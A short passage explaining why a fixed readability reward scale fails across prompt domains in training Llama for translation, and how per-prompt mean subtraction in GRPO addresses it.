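A fixed scale can still fail when the prompts change. Llama's translations of social media posts had an average readability of 0.74, with a standard deviation of 0.23, but its news translations averaged only 0.43. If the scale were set using the posts, the average news translation would score −1.4, so training would discourage most news translations, including good ones. Xu and colleagues avoid this by passing their combined reward to GRPO, which subtracts the mean for each prompt. The fixed reference then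 determines only how much each reward counts relative to the others.
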